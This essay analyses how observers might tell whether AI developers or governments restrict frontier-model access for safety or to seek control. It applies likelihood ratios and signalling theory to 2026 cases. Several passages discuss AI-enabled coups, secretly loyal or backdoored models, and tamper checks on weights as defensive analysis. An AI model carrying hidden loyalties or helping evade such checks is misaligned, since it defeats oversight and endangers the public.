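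The objection is weakest for models that aren't very dangerous. According to Toh and Jain, NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. A developer that cited catastrophic risk as its reason for keeping weights private then had less support for that reason than one that does so now. Even so, it may just have wanted to charge for the model.

### How narrow, for how long and for whom

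Developers who follow safety practice can be expected to narrow access to a dangerous model. But safety practice does not justify every way of doing so, and most of what an observer could still learn is in the details of the restrictions.

Some restrictions exclude more people than the danger requires. Shevlane thought blanket secrecy would usually be unnecessary, because outside researchers could send the developer a tool for examining the model and receive the results without holding the weights. Seger and colleagues write that someone testing a model's abilities often needs only to send it questions, while someone studying its internal workings needs nearly full access. The danger of publishing weights is therefore a good reason to refuse downloads, but a poor reason to stop auditors from questioning the model. Toh and Jain consider it a mistake to lock down systems that pose little risk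 out of fear of the most powerful ones.

The length of a restriction is harder to judge. Seger and colleagues recommend against publishing some models "at least not initially", since better defences may make publication safe later. A restriction meant to give defenders time loses that justification once they have used the time. But patches don't help against every danger. Restricting models trained on biological data is meant to make it harder to design or obtain a weapon, and that reason could hold for decades. To judge whether a restriction has lasted too long, an observer needs to know which danger it addresses and whether that danger has diminished. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, and there is no common standard for judging whether that was long.

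An observer can probably learn the most from whom a developer lets in. Safety is a reason to prefer people who will use a capability well and protect it, but not to prefer business partners or political allies. Seger and colleagues expected that developers with too many requests for access would show favouritism, give priority to collaborators who served their market interests and pick auditors unlikely to embarrass them. They suggested letting a body with several kinds of members decide which researchers get access. Developers can favour partners and allies without any plan to gain power, so a list full of them is still ambiguous. But sincere concern about danger explains such a list less well than it explains a short one.

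The same applies inside the company. In the invented example about theft, a list of 10 people who could each reach the weights alone left a risk of about 1% a year. Suppose instead that 50 people have access but any two must act together. A theft then needs at least two compromised people, and the yearly risk falls to about 0.12% even if they always manage to cooperate, so the larger group is safer. A developer who cares about security has good reason to adopt such a rule and apply it to senior people, because a thief who steals the chief executive's password gets whatever the chief executive can reach. Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious insider threat.

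A small group whose members can each act alone is bad security as well as a political danger, so safety concerns don't excuse it. Outsiders can seldom check whether a company has such a group, because a list of the people with access to the weights would also tell attackers whom to target. A company could publish its access rule without the names, but readers would have to trust that it follows the rule.

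## The view that procedure can separate the two

A developer sincerely concerned with safety and one seeking control may shut the same number of people out of a dangerous model, but their reasons differ, so they will probably go about it differently. Some writers therefore expect to learn more about a developer's motives from how it restricts access than from how much it does.

Louise Marie Hurel wrote *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, after the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hurel accepts that developers have reasonable grounds for giving different groups different levels of access, but objects that they answer to nobody for how they do it. She asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

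*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a similar gap in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with defenders. It distinguished the risk from the model's capabilities and the risk from who decides which institutions may use it. Restricting the model reduced the first risk but left a few people at a private company to choose who could prepare for attacks that might threaten whole states. The post called the restriction sensible but raised the concern that Anthropic chose by its own criteria, with no agreed framework. A company with worse motives could have decided in the same way, and outsiders would have had no standard to judge its choices by.

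A procedural feature helps to separate safety practice from control-seeking only if the two lead to different choices about it and it is hard to fake. The table rates seven features on both criteria. These ratings are judgements, because nobody has counted how often either kind of restrictor adopts each feature.

| Feature | Safety practice predicts | Control-seeking predicts | Cost of faking it |
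|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps access | Several independent holders | One holder, or several who depend on it | High, because real sharing gives the advantage away |
| Limits on the restrictor's leaders | The same checks for executives as for staff | Exemptions at the top | Low to announce, high if outsiders test the limits |
| Criteria published beforehand | Specific thresholds, written before the decision | Vague, secret or retrospective criteria | Low if vague, moderate if measurable |
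| End condition or review date | An end that depends on the danger | No end, or routine renewal | Low for a date, higher for a condition the restrictor can't influence |
| Appeal or outside review | A body that can reverse decisions | No review, or advice only | Low for an advisory panel, high for a binding one |
| Disclosure to those affected | Users know what they have lost and why | Silent limits | Low |
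| Equal treatment of equally dangerous models | The same limits, even at a loss | Strictness where it pays | High, because the restrictor loses real income |

### Who keeps access

Forethought reached its advice against sole access by weighing coup risk against proliferation risk, the danger that terrorists or hostile states get hold of a capability. It uses a matrix to compare the two risks when nobody has access, when one actor does and when access is shared more broadly. Access for one actor carries a very high coup risk.

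Each additional organisation with access could leak the capability, but sharing can still be safer overall because it can make a coup less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking the capability and a 2% chance of wanting to seize power with it. With three independent holders instead of one, the chance of a leak rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. But if any honest holder can stop the others, a coup requires all three to want one, and the chance of that falls from 2% to 0.0008%.

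Real organisations are never fully independent, and an honest holder may not notice a plot in time, so the true benefit would be smaller. A restrictor that considered coups very unlikely, or its partners very careless, might still sincerely prefer sole access. But a restrictor that takes both risks seriously has a good reason to share access with a few trusted organisations, while one that wants control has a good reason not to. Sharing is also hard to fake, because a capability that rivals can use no longer gives its holder the same advantage over them. For these two reasons, who keeps access is the most informative of the seven features.

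The right recipients depend on the capability. Forethought would not share military research widely, and would let private companies do such research only under government supervision. It would normally share strategic planning widely. If that proved too dangerous, it would still give access to developers' staff and board members, auditors, representatives of all political parties and foreign governments. This test would therefore count against a government that gave a powerful AI campaign adviser only to its own party, but not against one that kept weapons-design AI from the public.

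How independent the holders are matters as much as how many there are. On AXRP, Davidson said that two separate AI companies would provide much of the protection against coups, because each could check the other's models for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's system control a robot and let the other's shut it down. This works only if the two systems were developed separately. If three organisations hold a capability but all rely on one developer's model, a flaw or hidden loyalty in that model affects all three.

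Sharing can also be less generous than it appears. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June 2026, lists five ways in which a developer's staff can have better access than outsiders. The developer may never release its best model, or release it late. It may add safeguards that don't apply to its own staff, charge more than outsiders can pay or ration their use, or refuse to let them adapt the model to their work.

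Delay may become the most important of these if AI speeds up AI research. The post uses a forecast in which the best internal models make software research 84 times faster in February 2029, while models three months older make it about 9 times faster. The forecast is speculative, and according to the post, it probably overstates the gap for outsiders, who often do other kinds of work. But it shows how a developer could share every model three months late and still keep a large lead.

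Wide sharing doesn't clear a developer of suspicion either. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that someone planning a coup with secretly loyal AI would want to spread it widely. Davidson agreed that the plotter would probably deploy the AI faster than other companies deployed theirs, because a rival's systems in the army could obstruct the coup. Checking who keeps access can therefore reveal an attempt to monopolise a capability, but not a plan to put compromised systems everywhere.

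### Limits on the people in charge

Companies usually design their security to stop outsiders and ordinary employees, and executives can grant exceptions. Forethought, which worries most about senior insiders, wants security to stop executives too.

It suggests several ways to do this. A developer could avoid training a version without safeguards, so that executives have no such version to demand. It could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several safe places, so that a later mismatch would reveal tampering. A designated team could try, under realistic conditions, to get unauthorised access and insert a secret loyalty. The developer could also exclude executives when it first gives hacking tools to its own defenders.

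A company that restricts access for safety would be expected to adopt limits like these, partly because an attacker can steal an executive's credentials. Forethought adds that a leader might consider a coup only after a superintelligent model without safeguards identified it as the best way to achieve his goals. On this account, the limits protect a company even if its chief executive has no such ambition today. A leader who restricts access to gain control would be expected to want an exemption and to have a respectable reason for it.

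Exempting leaders from checks is currently weak evidence of control-seeking, though, because such exemptions seem to be normal. Davidson said on AXRP that there are few effective checks on the heads of AI companies. If most safety-minded developers also leave their chief executives unchecked, finding one more such company tells an observer little. Forethought acknowledges innocent reasons for exempting leaders, since logs take time to keep and a court may demand them as evidence. Finding a leader who accepts the same checks as the staff would be more informative, because a leader who wanted sole control would lose something valuable by accepting them.

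Such checks are easy to announce, so their value depends on whether outsiders can test them. Davidson suggested that developers deposit copies of their weights in a secure place, so that others could examine them years later with better methods. A developer that had inserted a secret loyalty could not then destroy the evidence. Filan objected that the developer might deposit a different model from the one it was running. Davidson thought that comparing fingerprints of the two would mostly solve this, but conceded that trickery was still possible.

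### Criteria, end dates, appeals and disclosure

Developers that restrict access can easily adopt most of these features on paper, so the details matter. A safety-minded developer usually knows which capabilities worry it and can say beforehand which test results would lead it to restrict a model. A control-seeking developer benefits from deciding case by case, because it can then find a reason to exclude anyone inconvenient. Criteria that a developer writes after the decision are nearly worthless as evidence, since it can fit them to the result.

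RUSI's main example of unpublished criteria is an American executive order of June 2026, which provides for the government to preview new models above a classified threshold. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, spells out the AI Office's powers to demand access to models and evaluate them. Hurel thinks government access can be legitimate in either system. The difference is that a company can check a demand from the AI Office against the law.

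Hurel also objects to terms such as "trusted partner", which sound like technical levels of access but may be political judgements. Keeping thresholds secret can have an innocent purpose, since a published threshold could help a hostile state work out what the government can detect. Even so, governments could agree on a common procedure for setting thresholds without publishing the figures. A control-seeking restrictor can easily publish vague criteria without really constraining itself, but measurable ones may one day require it to release a model it would rather keep.

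Hurel bases her approach to time limits on information security principles, under which people should get only the access they need, for a limited time and in proportion to the purpose. She asks whether the executive order's thirty days of early access are the minimum that a review requires or simply "the period that proved negotiable". Someone who restricts access for safety reasons should be able to answer such a question by pointing to the danger.

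A review date is weak evidence of good faith because the restrictor can renew the restriction every time. A condition outside the restrictor's control is more convincing. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* predicts that competitors, and eventually open models, will have similar hacking capabilities. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting the original protects hardly anybody. A developer could commit in advance to lifting its restriction at that point, and would lose little by doing so if safety were its only reason for the restriction.

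An organization that restricts access for safety has reason to want appeals, because it will make mistakes. If it wrongly turns away a hospital network, attackers may find flaws that the network's own staff could have fixed. An organization seeking control doesn't want anyone to be able to reverse its decisions, but it can tolerate an advisory panel it is free to ignore. A contract between a developer and a government can be a firmer constraint because, as Forethought notes, the government can't change the developer's terms of service on its own. Forethought finds such contracts especially promising because they are fairly easy to set up and would address a significant part of the risk of a coup.

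The reviewer's own interests can undermine the review. Hurel warns that, without common standards, each developer must negotiate with the government alone and may have little power to refuse what it wants. A government that wants a model before everyone else is a poor judge of who else should have it. A court or a body with mixed membership would be a more convincing reviewer, though probably a slower one.

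People also have to know about a restriction before they can appeal against it. A developer may have a good reason not to explain how a filter works, since the explanation could help attackers get round it, but it can usually say that the filter exists. Anthropic's short-lived policy of silently degrading some answers would fail this test whatever the motive. Developers have a stronger case for not naming everyone who has special access. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* suggested that hackers would target known recipients and that other organisations would pester the developer for the same treatment. Other commenters found these reasons unconvincing.

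Disclosure is so easy that nearly any restrictor would do it, so it is almost no evidence of good faith. A restrictor that refuses to disclose without a security reason looks worse, since it has passed up an easy way to reassure people. The same applies to review dates and advisory panels, so the absence of these measures usually deserves more attention than their presence.

### Equal treatment at a cost

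If a company restricts one model because it can help people break into computers, it should apply similar limits to any other model that is equally good at this. A company acting for safety would be expected to do so even for its best-selling product. If it were seeking control, it would be expected to set strict limits on rivals, or on products that were not going to earn much, and to be lenient elsewhere. The same test applies to a government that restricts one company's model but not another's equally dangerous one.

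This feature is expensive to fake because the restrictor gives up sales. A control-seeking company might still accept that loss if it expected to gain more from power later, so the sacrifice isn't proof of a safety motive. But it does rule out a company that talks about danger while restricting nothing it wanted to sell.

The observer also has to check that the sacrifice is real. Hurel points out that giving the US government early access can help a developer win contracts, and that being a trusted partner may be worth more than the independence the developer gives up. A restriction that loses ordinary customers may then be profitable overall. The comparison is also hard to make within one developer, which seldom has two equally dangerous models on sale at the same time. Observers will often have to compare different developers, and for that they need a fair measure of danger.

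### Comparing restrictions with measured danger

The standard remedy for a confounder is to measure it, as epidemiologists do when they compare patients who are equally ill. For AI, independent testers would have to measure how dangerous each model was. Observers could then look for developers that restricted access more than others whose models had similar results.

Suppose that half of frontier models are dangerous and half are mild. Safety-minded developers narrow access to 85% of the dangerous models and 5% of the mild ones, while control-seeking developers narrow access to 95% of both. As in the earlier illustrations, 2% of developers are control-seeking. The table shows what an observer would conclude after seeing a developer narrow access to a model.

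| Independent test result | Likelihood ratio of narrowing | Probability of control-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and the test is always right | 1.12 | 2.2% |
| Mild, and the test is always right | 19 | 28% |
| Mild, but the test is wrong 10% of the time | 7.3 | 13% |

A small error in the test more than halves the ratio. Some models that the test labels mild are actually dangerous, and safety-minded developers nearly always restrict those, so innocent developers come under suspicion. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they measure illness imperfectly, and they call it residual confounding.

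A restriction can cover more functions than the danger explains, as well as exclude more people. Forethought thinks that most capabilities can be public with negligible risk. If tests show that a model's only dangerous function is hacking, its developer has a reason to block that function, or to withhold the whole model until the block works. Once the block is reliable, the danger is a weaker reason to withhold the model's other functions.

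The method fails when the developer restricting access also does the testing. A control-seeking developer can report that every model it wants to keep to itself is dangerous. Observers who trust the report will put the developer in the top row of the table and raise their estimate of the probability that it is seeking control from 2% to only 2.2%. Outside testers solve this only if they can examine the same model that the developer's staff use, and the developer usually decides whether they can.

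The discussion under *Model access for third-parties* shows how uneven this access was in the summer of 2026. One reply said that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had publicly stated that OpenAI let it evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release. Another said that Apollo Research, which also tests models, had no access to Fable 5 without the strict filters on AI research. A METR researcher wrote that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would seriously hinder METR's measurement of AI research ability. A tester in that position might underestimate a model's danger because the filters hid its most dangerous abilities, which would make an innocent developer's restriction look excessive.

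European rules don't yet settle the matter. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but RUSI notes the code doesn't define the phrase. Hurel adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also a regulator. Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to complain. However, the METR researcher said METR keeps editorial control of its reports and states which version of a model it tested.

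Even a tester with full access can misjudge a model's danger. Developers admit that many of their tests use harmless substitutes for real attacks, and that the results depend on the software built around the model. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. A test of the model alone might have understated what skilled attackers could do with it.

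However good the tests are, an observer learns almost nothing from the comparison when a model is truly dangerous, because both control-seeking and safety-minded developers will restrict it. In that case, the observer has to rely on the other procedural features.

None of those features needs to be decisive on its own. Two independent features with a likelihood ratio of 7 each have a combined ratio of 49, which is enough to raise a probability from 2% to 50%. But two missing features often have the same cause, and then they should count for less than two independent pieces of evidence. A small company with few lawyers, or one that had to act in a hurry, may well have neither published criteria nor an appeals process.

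### Decisions made in a hurry

The most serious objection to judging those who restrict access by their procedures is that they may have to act quickly. A developer may discover a dangerous capability only when it tests a finished model. Its published rules may not cover the case, it won't have an appeals body, and it will probably share the model with organisations whose staff it already knows. Waiting to fix these gaps could be worse, since rivals might soon have similar capabilities. An observer who treated every gap in procedure as a sign of control-seeking would mostly accuse people who were trying to prevent harm.

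*The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism of Forethought's recommendations. It calls them reasonable but argues that they assume gradual progress, with enough time for norms and institutions to form before the most dangerous capabilities arrive. It argues that Mythos arrived too soon for that. If this is right, sincere developers will often fail the test for the next few years.

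The objection applies much more to some features than to others. A developer can tell users about a restriction and set a review date on the day it decides. It can usually share a model with two or three organisations almost as quickly as with one. Excluding the chief executive takes longer if the company has never done it, but the company can arrange this, and publish thresholds, before any emergency. A binding appeals body may take many months to set up, so its absence in the first weeks shows very little.

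The same gap becomes stronger evidence of control-seeking the longer it lasts. Suppose that in the first week 80% of safety-minded restrictors and 95% of control-seeking ones have no appeals process. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises a 2% suspicion of control-seeking only to 2.4%. If after a year 20% of the safety-minded restrictors and 85% of the control-seeking ones still have none, the ratio is 4.25 and the same 2% suspicion rises to 8%. These figures are invented too, but the direction is probably right, because a sincere restrictor no longer has an excuse once it has had time to set up an appeals process.

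Hurel admits that standards bodies move more slowly than governments that treat AI as a security emergency. She therefore proposes that developers and governments agree now on minimum disclosure, a shared vocabulary for levels of access, and published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as trusted. Formal standards could follow. This would give observers something to check before the slower institutions existed.

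If dangerous models keep arriving every few months, each one can be a new emergency, and a restrictor could improvise indefinitely without appearing to miss a deadline. Observers can partly deal with this by following the restrictor's behaviour across models. They can reasonably excuse improvisation over the first model of its kind, but by the third the developer has had the time it claimed to lack.

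## The view that the sign stays noisy whatever the procedure

The seven features in the earlier table help an observer only if restrictors with different motives keep behaving differently once they know what observers look for. Sceptics doubt this will happen, and also point out that motives can be mixed, leaders change, and much of the evidence is secret.

### When copying good procedure pays

Mimicry resembles a problem in hiring, where applicants can choose what to show an employer. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) asked when an employer can still learn something from a sign that applicants choose. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can see only their education, which adds nothing to their value. Getting y units of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The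 employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

A less productive applicant who gets the required education, y*, ends up with 2 − y*. If y* is above 1, that is less than the 1 he could have had without it. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. If education cost everyone the same, both kinds would make the same choice and no requirement could sort them.

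Spence also showed that a useless requirement can last. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone without the diploma is unproductive. If the diploma is easy enough to get, everybody gets one, so the employer never hires anyone who could prove the assumption wrong and keeps requiring a diploma that conveys no information.

The same reasoning applies to a restrictor's procedures. Let G be what a restrictor gains when people trust it, such as lighter regulation, and let C be what a procedural feature costs it. The feature separates the two kinds of restrictor only if

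C(safety) < G(safety) and C(control) > G(control)

The second condition means that the control-seeker would lose more by faking the feature than it would gain. Suppose that trust is worth 10 to either kind of restrictor. Each loses 1 by publishing vague criteria, so both do it. Accepting a binding outside review would take 4 from the safety-minded restrictor in time and staff, but the control-seeker would lose 15 because the reviewers may let rivals in, so only the safety-minded restrictor accepts.

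### Costly signals from AI developers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it fails to keep its word, and describes four kinds. A developer ties its hands by making a public commitment, for example to test its models. It incurs sunk costs at the start, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities. Instalment costs come later, as with continuing verification of AI systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the developer can offset them over time, as with investments in interpretable models.

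One of CSET's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first release of Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treated the lost revenue as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, and contrasted the delay with the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have caused. CSET thought Anthropic wanted to encourage responsible norms and did not expect to recover the money through a larger market share. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Fortune (2024) later noted that she had praised a rival.

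The delay is better evidence than a statement of values, because it cost the developer sales. But it separates the two kinds of developer only if a control-seeking company would have refused to give up those sales. A company that hoped to hold the most powerful AI in ten years' time might willingly give up a few months' sales to gain a reputation for restraint.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) develop this objection for governments, asking how the United States could assure its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk and instalment costs won't provide this assurance, because a government incurs them whatever it does later. An aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, since it also gets the chance to eventually dominate. It will therefore incur the same costs to feign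 restraint.

The two papers use the same four categories but disagree about instalment costs. Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the prize. Patell and Guest consider a prize that could put a state beyond other states' control, whereas most commercial restrictions offer far less. For an ordinary restriction, a few months' lost revenue may well exceed what a control-seeker would pay. That loss is least likely to deter a control-seeker when the restriction covers the capabilities that worry Forethought most.

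### What mimicry does to the numbers

Suppose again that 2% of restrictors are control-seeking, and that 90% of these and 30% of safety-minded restrictors fail to publish criteria before they restrict a model. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. Missing criteria then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise the probability of control-seeking from 2% to about 6%. If control-seekers learn to publish criteria and only 40% still fail to, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

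The table adds a third case, in which publishing criteria has become routine for nearly everyone.

| Situation | Control-seekers without criteria | Safety-minded restrictors without criteria | Probability of control-seeking if criteria are missing | Probability if criteria are published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mimicry | 90% | 30% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| After mimicry | 40% | 30% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
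| Criteria are routine | 10% | 2% | 9.3% | 1.8% |

Publishing criteria is very reassuring before control-seekers start to mimic it. Once it is routine, it lowers the probability of control-seeking only from 2% to 1.8%. But failing to publish criteria becomes a stronger warning than it was at first, because safety-minded restrictors now nearly always publish them.

But that warning applies to few control-seekers. Among 1,000 restrictors, about 22 would lack published criteria, and two of those would be control-seeking. The other 18 control-seekers would have published criteria, as most restrictors would. An observer can therefore treat a gap in procedure as a reason to look closer, but can't conclude from the absence of gaps that a restrictor isn't seeking control.

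*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this kind of change among the difficulties with developers' signals of good intent. It considers how easy a signal is to fake and how its meaning shifts over time as people respond to perverse incentives. An observer who learned in 2026 what good procedure implied might be wrong by 2028, even if the procedures looked the same.

### Designing a test that people will try to pass

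Observers can also respond to mimicry by changing the test. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance gives him 1 and rejection −1, so he changes his features whenever that would turn a rejection into an acceptance at a cost below 2.

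Their example is the number of books in a home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used that number to choose pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. A school that expects this can raise its requirement. Suppose a place at the school is worth the price of 50 books to any family. If the school wants children whose homes originally had at least 100 books, it should ask for 150. Families with fewer than 100 won't find it worth buying enough, but families with 100 will have to buy 50 they don't need.

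Raising the requirements for AI restrictions would have the same drawback. An observer could insist on measurable thresholds, because vague principles are so easy to adopt that they aren't informative, but safety-minded companies would also have to pay for the extra testing and paperwork. Small companies would probably find this hardest, and some would fail the test because they couldn't afford the extra work.

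A restrictor can copy good procedure only if it knows what observers are looking for, so observers might prefer to keep their test secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that such secrecy is fragile, because information about a rule leaks and outsiders can often work the rule out from its results. Observers who demand published criteria from restrictors would also find it awkward to hide their own.

The mathematics helps only a little. For some kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design a nearly optimal rule, but for costs in general the problem is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding a rule that is only locally best, meaning no small change improves it. These results matter little when the test has seven features. The harder problem is that nobody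 knows what it would cost a control-seeking AI company to look safe, whereas Jury knows what it costs Contestant to change his features.

### Several features from one decision

An observer could combine several weak signs, since independent likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose three features are missing and each absence has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the absences are independent, the combined ratio is 27, which raises the probability of control-seeking from 2% to about 36%.

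But suppose that a chief executive decided on the restriction overnight, without consulting the board or the lawyers, and that this is why there are no published criteria, no review date and no appeals process. Once the observer knows about the first gap, the other two add no evidence, and the probability of control-seeking reaches only about 6%. In an intermediate case, each further gap might be 1.5 times as likely under control-seeking as under safety practice, given the gaps already known. The combined ratio is then 6.75 and the probability about 12%.

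A longer checklist can therefore make an observer more confident without adding much evidence. Features that different people decide at different times are more useful. For example, a company may choose its partners in April, set its executives' access in a separate security review, and decide a year later whether to end the restriction. Haste might explain the first choice but not all three.

A policy's good features can also share a cause. A company can copy a rival's entire policy or buy one from a law firm, and an observer who then treats its criteria, review date and advisory panel as three separate reassurances overcounts the evidence.

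### Mixed motives

The matrix that Heuer recommended to analysts treats safety practice and control-seeking as competing explanations, but a company may restrict a model for both reasons. Its leaders may believe the model is dangerous and also be pleased that their rivals can't use it.

Several critics of the large AI companies describe their motives this way. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published in autumn 2026, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, says he thinks many of the companies' views about safety are very genuinely held, but he warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". In the same article, Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher, questions why the companies called for slower development just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. She attributes the call to both safety concerns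 and commercial anxiety.

After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcaster that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group and could justify this in various ways, according to Index.vn. He called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his criticism may have had mixed motives too.

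Mixed motives change what procedural evidence can show. Suppose that of 1,000 actors who restrict access, 20 care only about control, 300 take safety seriously but also welcome the power, and 680 care only about safety. Suppose also that 90% of the first group, 60% of the second and 30% of the third restrict access without independent review.

That gives 402 restrictors without review, of whom 18 care only about control, 180 have mixed motives and 204 care only about safety. If control-seeking means caring only about control, its probability rises from 2% to 4.5%. If it includes the mixed group, its probability rises from 32% to 49%. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of where the observer draws the line between welcoming power and seeking it.

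A restrictor may not know whether it is seeking control or acting for safety. People who would benefit from a restriction may find the argument for it more convincing and then defend it sincerely, so even a perfect test of honesty would not detect this bias. An observer might learn more by asking whether the restrictor would have made the same choice if it had gained nothing, which is why limits that cost it significant income are useful evidence.

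A blunter argument is that the motive makes no difference. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, wrote in June 2026 that he couldn't tell whether the US government feared the new models or was pretending to. He thought the public would lose access either way. This is true on the day of the restriction, but the motive affects what happens afterwards. Unlike a government that wants a monopoly, one that is really afraid has a reason to restore access once the danger has passed.

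### Leaders who come later

Even a perfect reading of motive would apply only to the people who made the decision. Patell and Guest call this problem "type shift", because in the standard models of signalling a sender's type, meaning its hidden character, stays fixed. In practice, as Howard noted, the people in charge change, and their aims can change too. Outsiders may also expect officials to become more aggressive as domination becomes possible, and officials' earlier conduct is weak evidence of how they would use power on a scale nobody has held before.

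If each new leadership of a company or government has a 2% chance of being control-seeking, a restriction that lasts through six of them has about an 11% chance of being under a control-seeking one at some point. Examining the original decision would not reveal this, because the people who made it were sincere.

The delayed release of Claude shows how quickly a signal can go out of date, even without a change of leaders. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post by a critic of Anthropic. The critic claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, but that it later released what it described as frontier models. If the claim is correct, it has at least three possible explanations. The early restraint may have been insincere, the leaders may have changed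 their minds, or they may have kept the same aims and decided that restraint no longer served them once competitors had caught up.

Critics tend to choose the first explanation. In 2026, amid growing competition, Anthropic amended one of its core safety principles. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. But a sincere company under commercial pressure might make the same change.

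Other institutions can exploit a sincere restriction too. Alberto claims that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview inspired the US government when it later had Fable 5 withdrawn and sought to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government had its own reasons. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that it was acting on security concerns. If Anthropic's example did influence it, this is the precedent the Stimson Center warned of, except that a government followed it rather than a less friendly company.

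### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Outsiders need evidence about the danger to test a safety claim, and some of that evidence is itself dangerous. A company that says its model has found flaws in widely used software can't publish them until they are fixed, and one that says its model could help make a biological weapon can't publish the instructions. Secrecy is therefore most justified when the claimed danger is greatest, and a control-seeking company can give the same reason for keeping evidence secret.

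Companies can publish a great deal without removing the problem. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that the Mythos Preview system card ran to 244 pages. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines such documents from four developers, though not that one. It assesses whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the precautions and the remaining risk. Where the reader can't, the document may still be candid and useful, but the reader has to rely on the company's own judgement.

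Patell and Guest explain why a promise of restraint is particularly hard to check. An adversary would have to establish that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't do what the promise rules out, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. An outsider who wants to know whether a company's executives have exclusive access has the same two problems on a smaller scale.

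Suppose 60% of those who restrict access for safety really limit their own leaders' access, while only 5% of those who seek control do. An observer who could confirm the limits would lower the probability of control-seeking from 2% to about 0.2%. But if the observer can see only an announcement of the limits, and 50% of control-seekers make the same announcement, the probability falls to about 1.7%.

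Trusted inspectors can help because they can examine evidence too sensitive to publish. But the public then has to trust the inspectors, and whoever restricts access often chooses them. CSET acknowledges that transparency for the sake of signalling can conflict with privacy and security.

### Replies to the sceptics

A noisy sign is a poor basis for accusing anyone, but it can still help people decide whom to question. In the earlier example, courts, legislators and campaigners could contest only 50 restrictions, and choosing them at random would find about one control-seeker. Choosing only from restrictors without published criteria should find about three before mimicry and 1.3 after it. Once criteria are routine, contesting all 22 cases without criteria and another 28 chosen at random should find two or three.

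The observer also doesn't need to know precisely what faking costs. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using deliberately inaccurate assumptions about the spammers' costs. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the spammers did only a little gaming. Spam is far more common than restrictions on frontier models, so this result is only modestly encouraging.

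Features that require a sacrifice are a stronger reply, because some of them stay informative even when control-seekers try to mimic them. The conclusion that a determined control-seeker will make any sacrifice applies only to sacrifices that leave its path to control intact. A company that loses a few months' revenue can still seize power later, but one that really shares control gives up what a control-seeker wants. Making control more valuable doesn't make sharing easier to fake, because the sacrifice grows too. Patell and Guest call the extreme version a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared conduct difficult or impossible whatever the actor's intentions. They admit that most such guarantees for AI depend on unsolved technical problems, including how to make a model refuse certain requests reliably.

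There may also be few features that a safety-minded developer can adopt and a control-seeking one won't. Spence points out that a difference in signaling costs isn't enough if education comes only in units of 1 or 3. One unit doesn't distinguish the productive applicants, and three cost them more than they gain. AI developers face a similar gap between publishing a policy, which any developer can easily do, and publishing a dangerous model's weights, which a safety-minded developer can't responsibly do. Binding review and shared access lie between the two.

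Audits can fill part of that gap by making an easily faked feature risky to fake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the element missing from models like that of Jury and Contestant. Suppose a company spends 1 to pretend that its executives accept the same checks as the staff, gains 5 from the pretence, and would lose 20 if exposed. The pretence is no longer worthwhile once auditors catch more than one in five such companies. This works only if exposure comes while it can still hurt the company.

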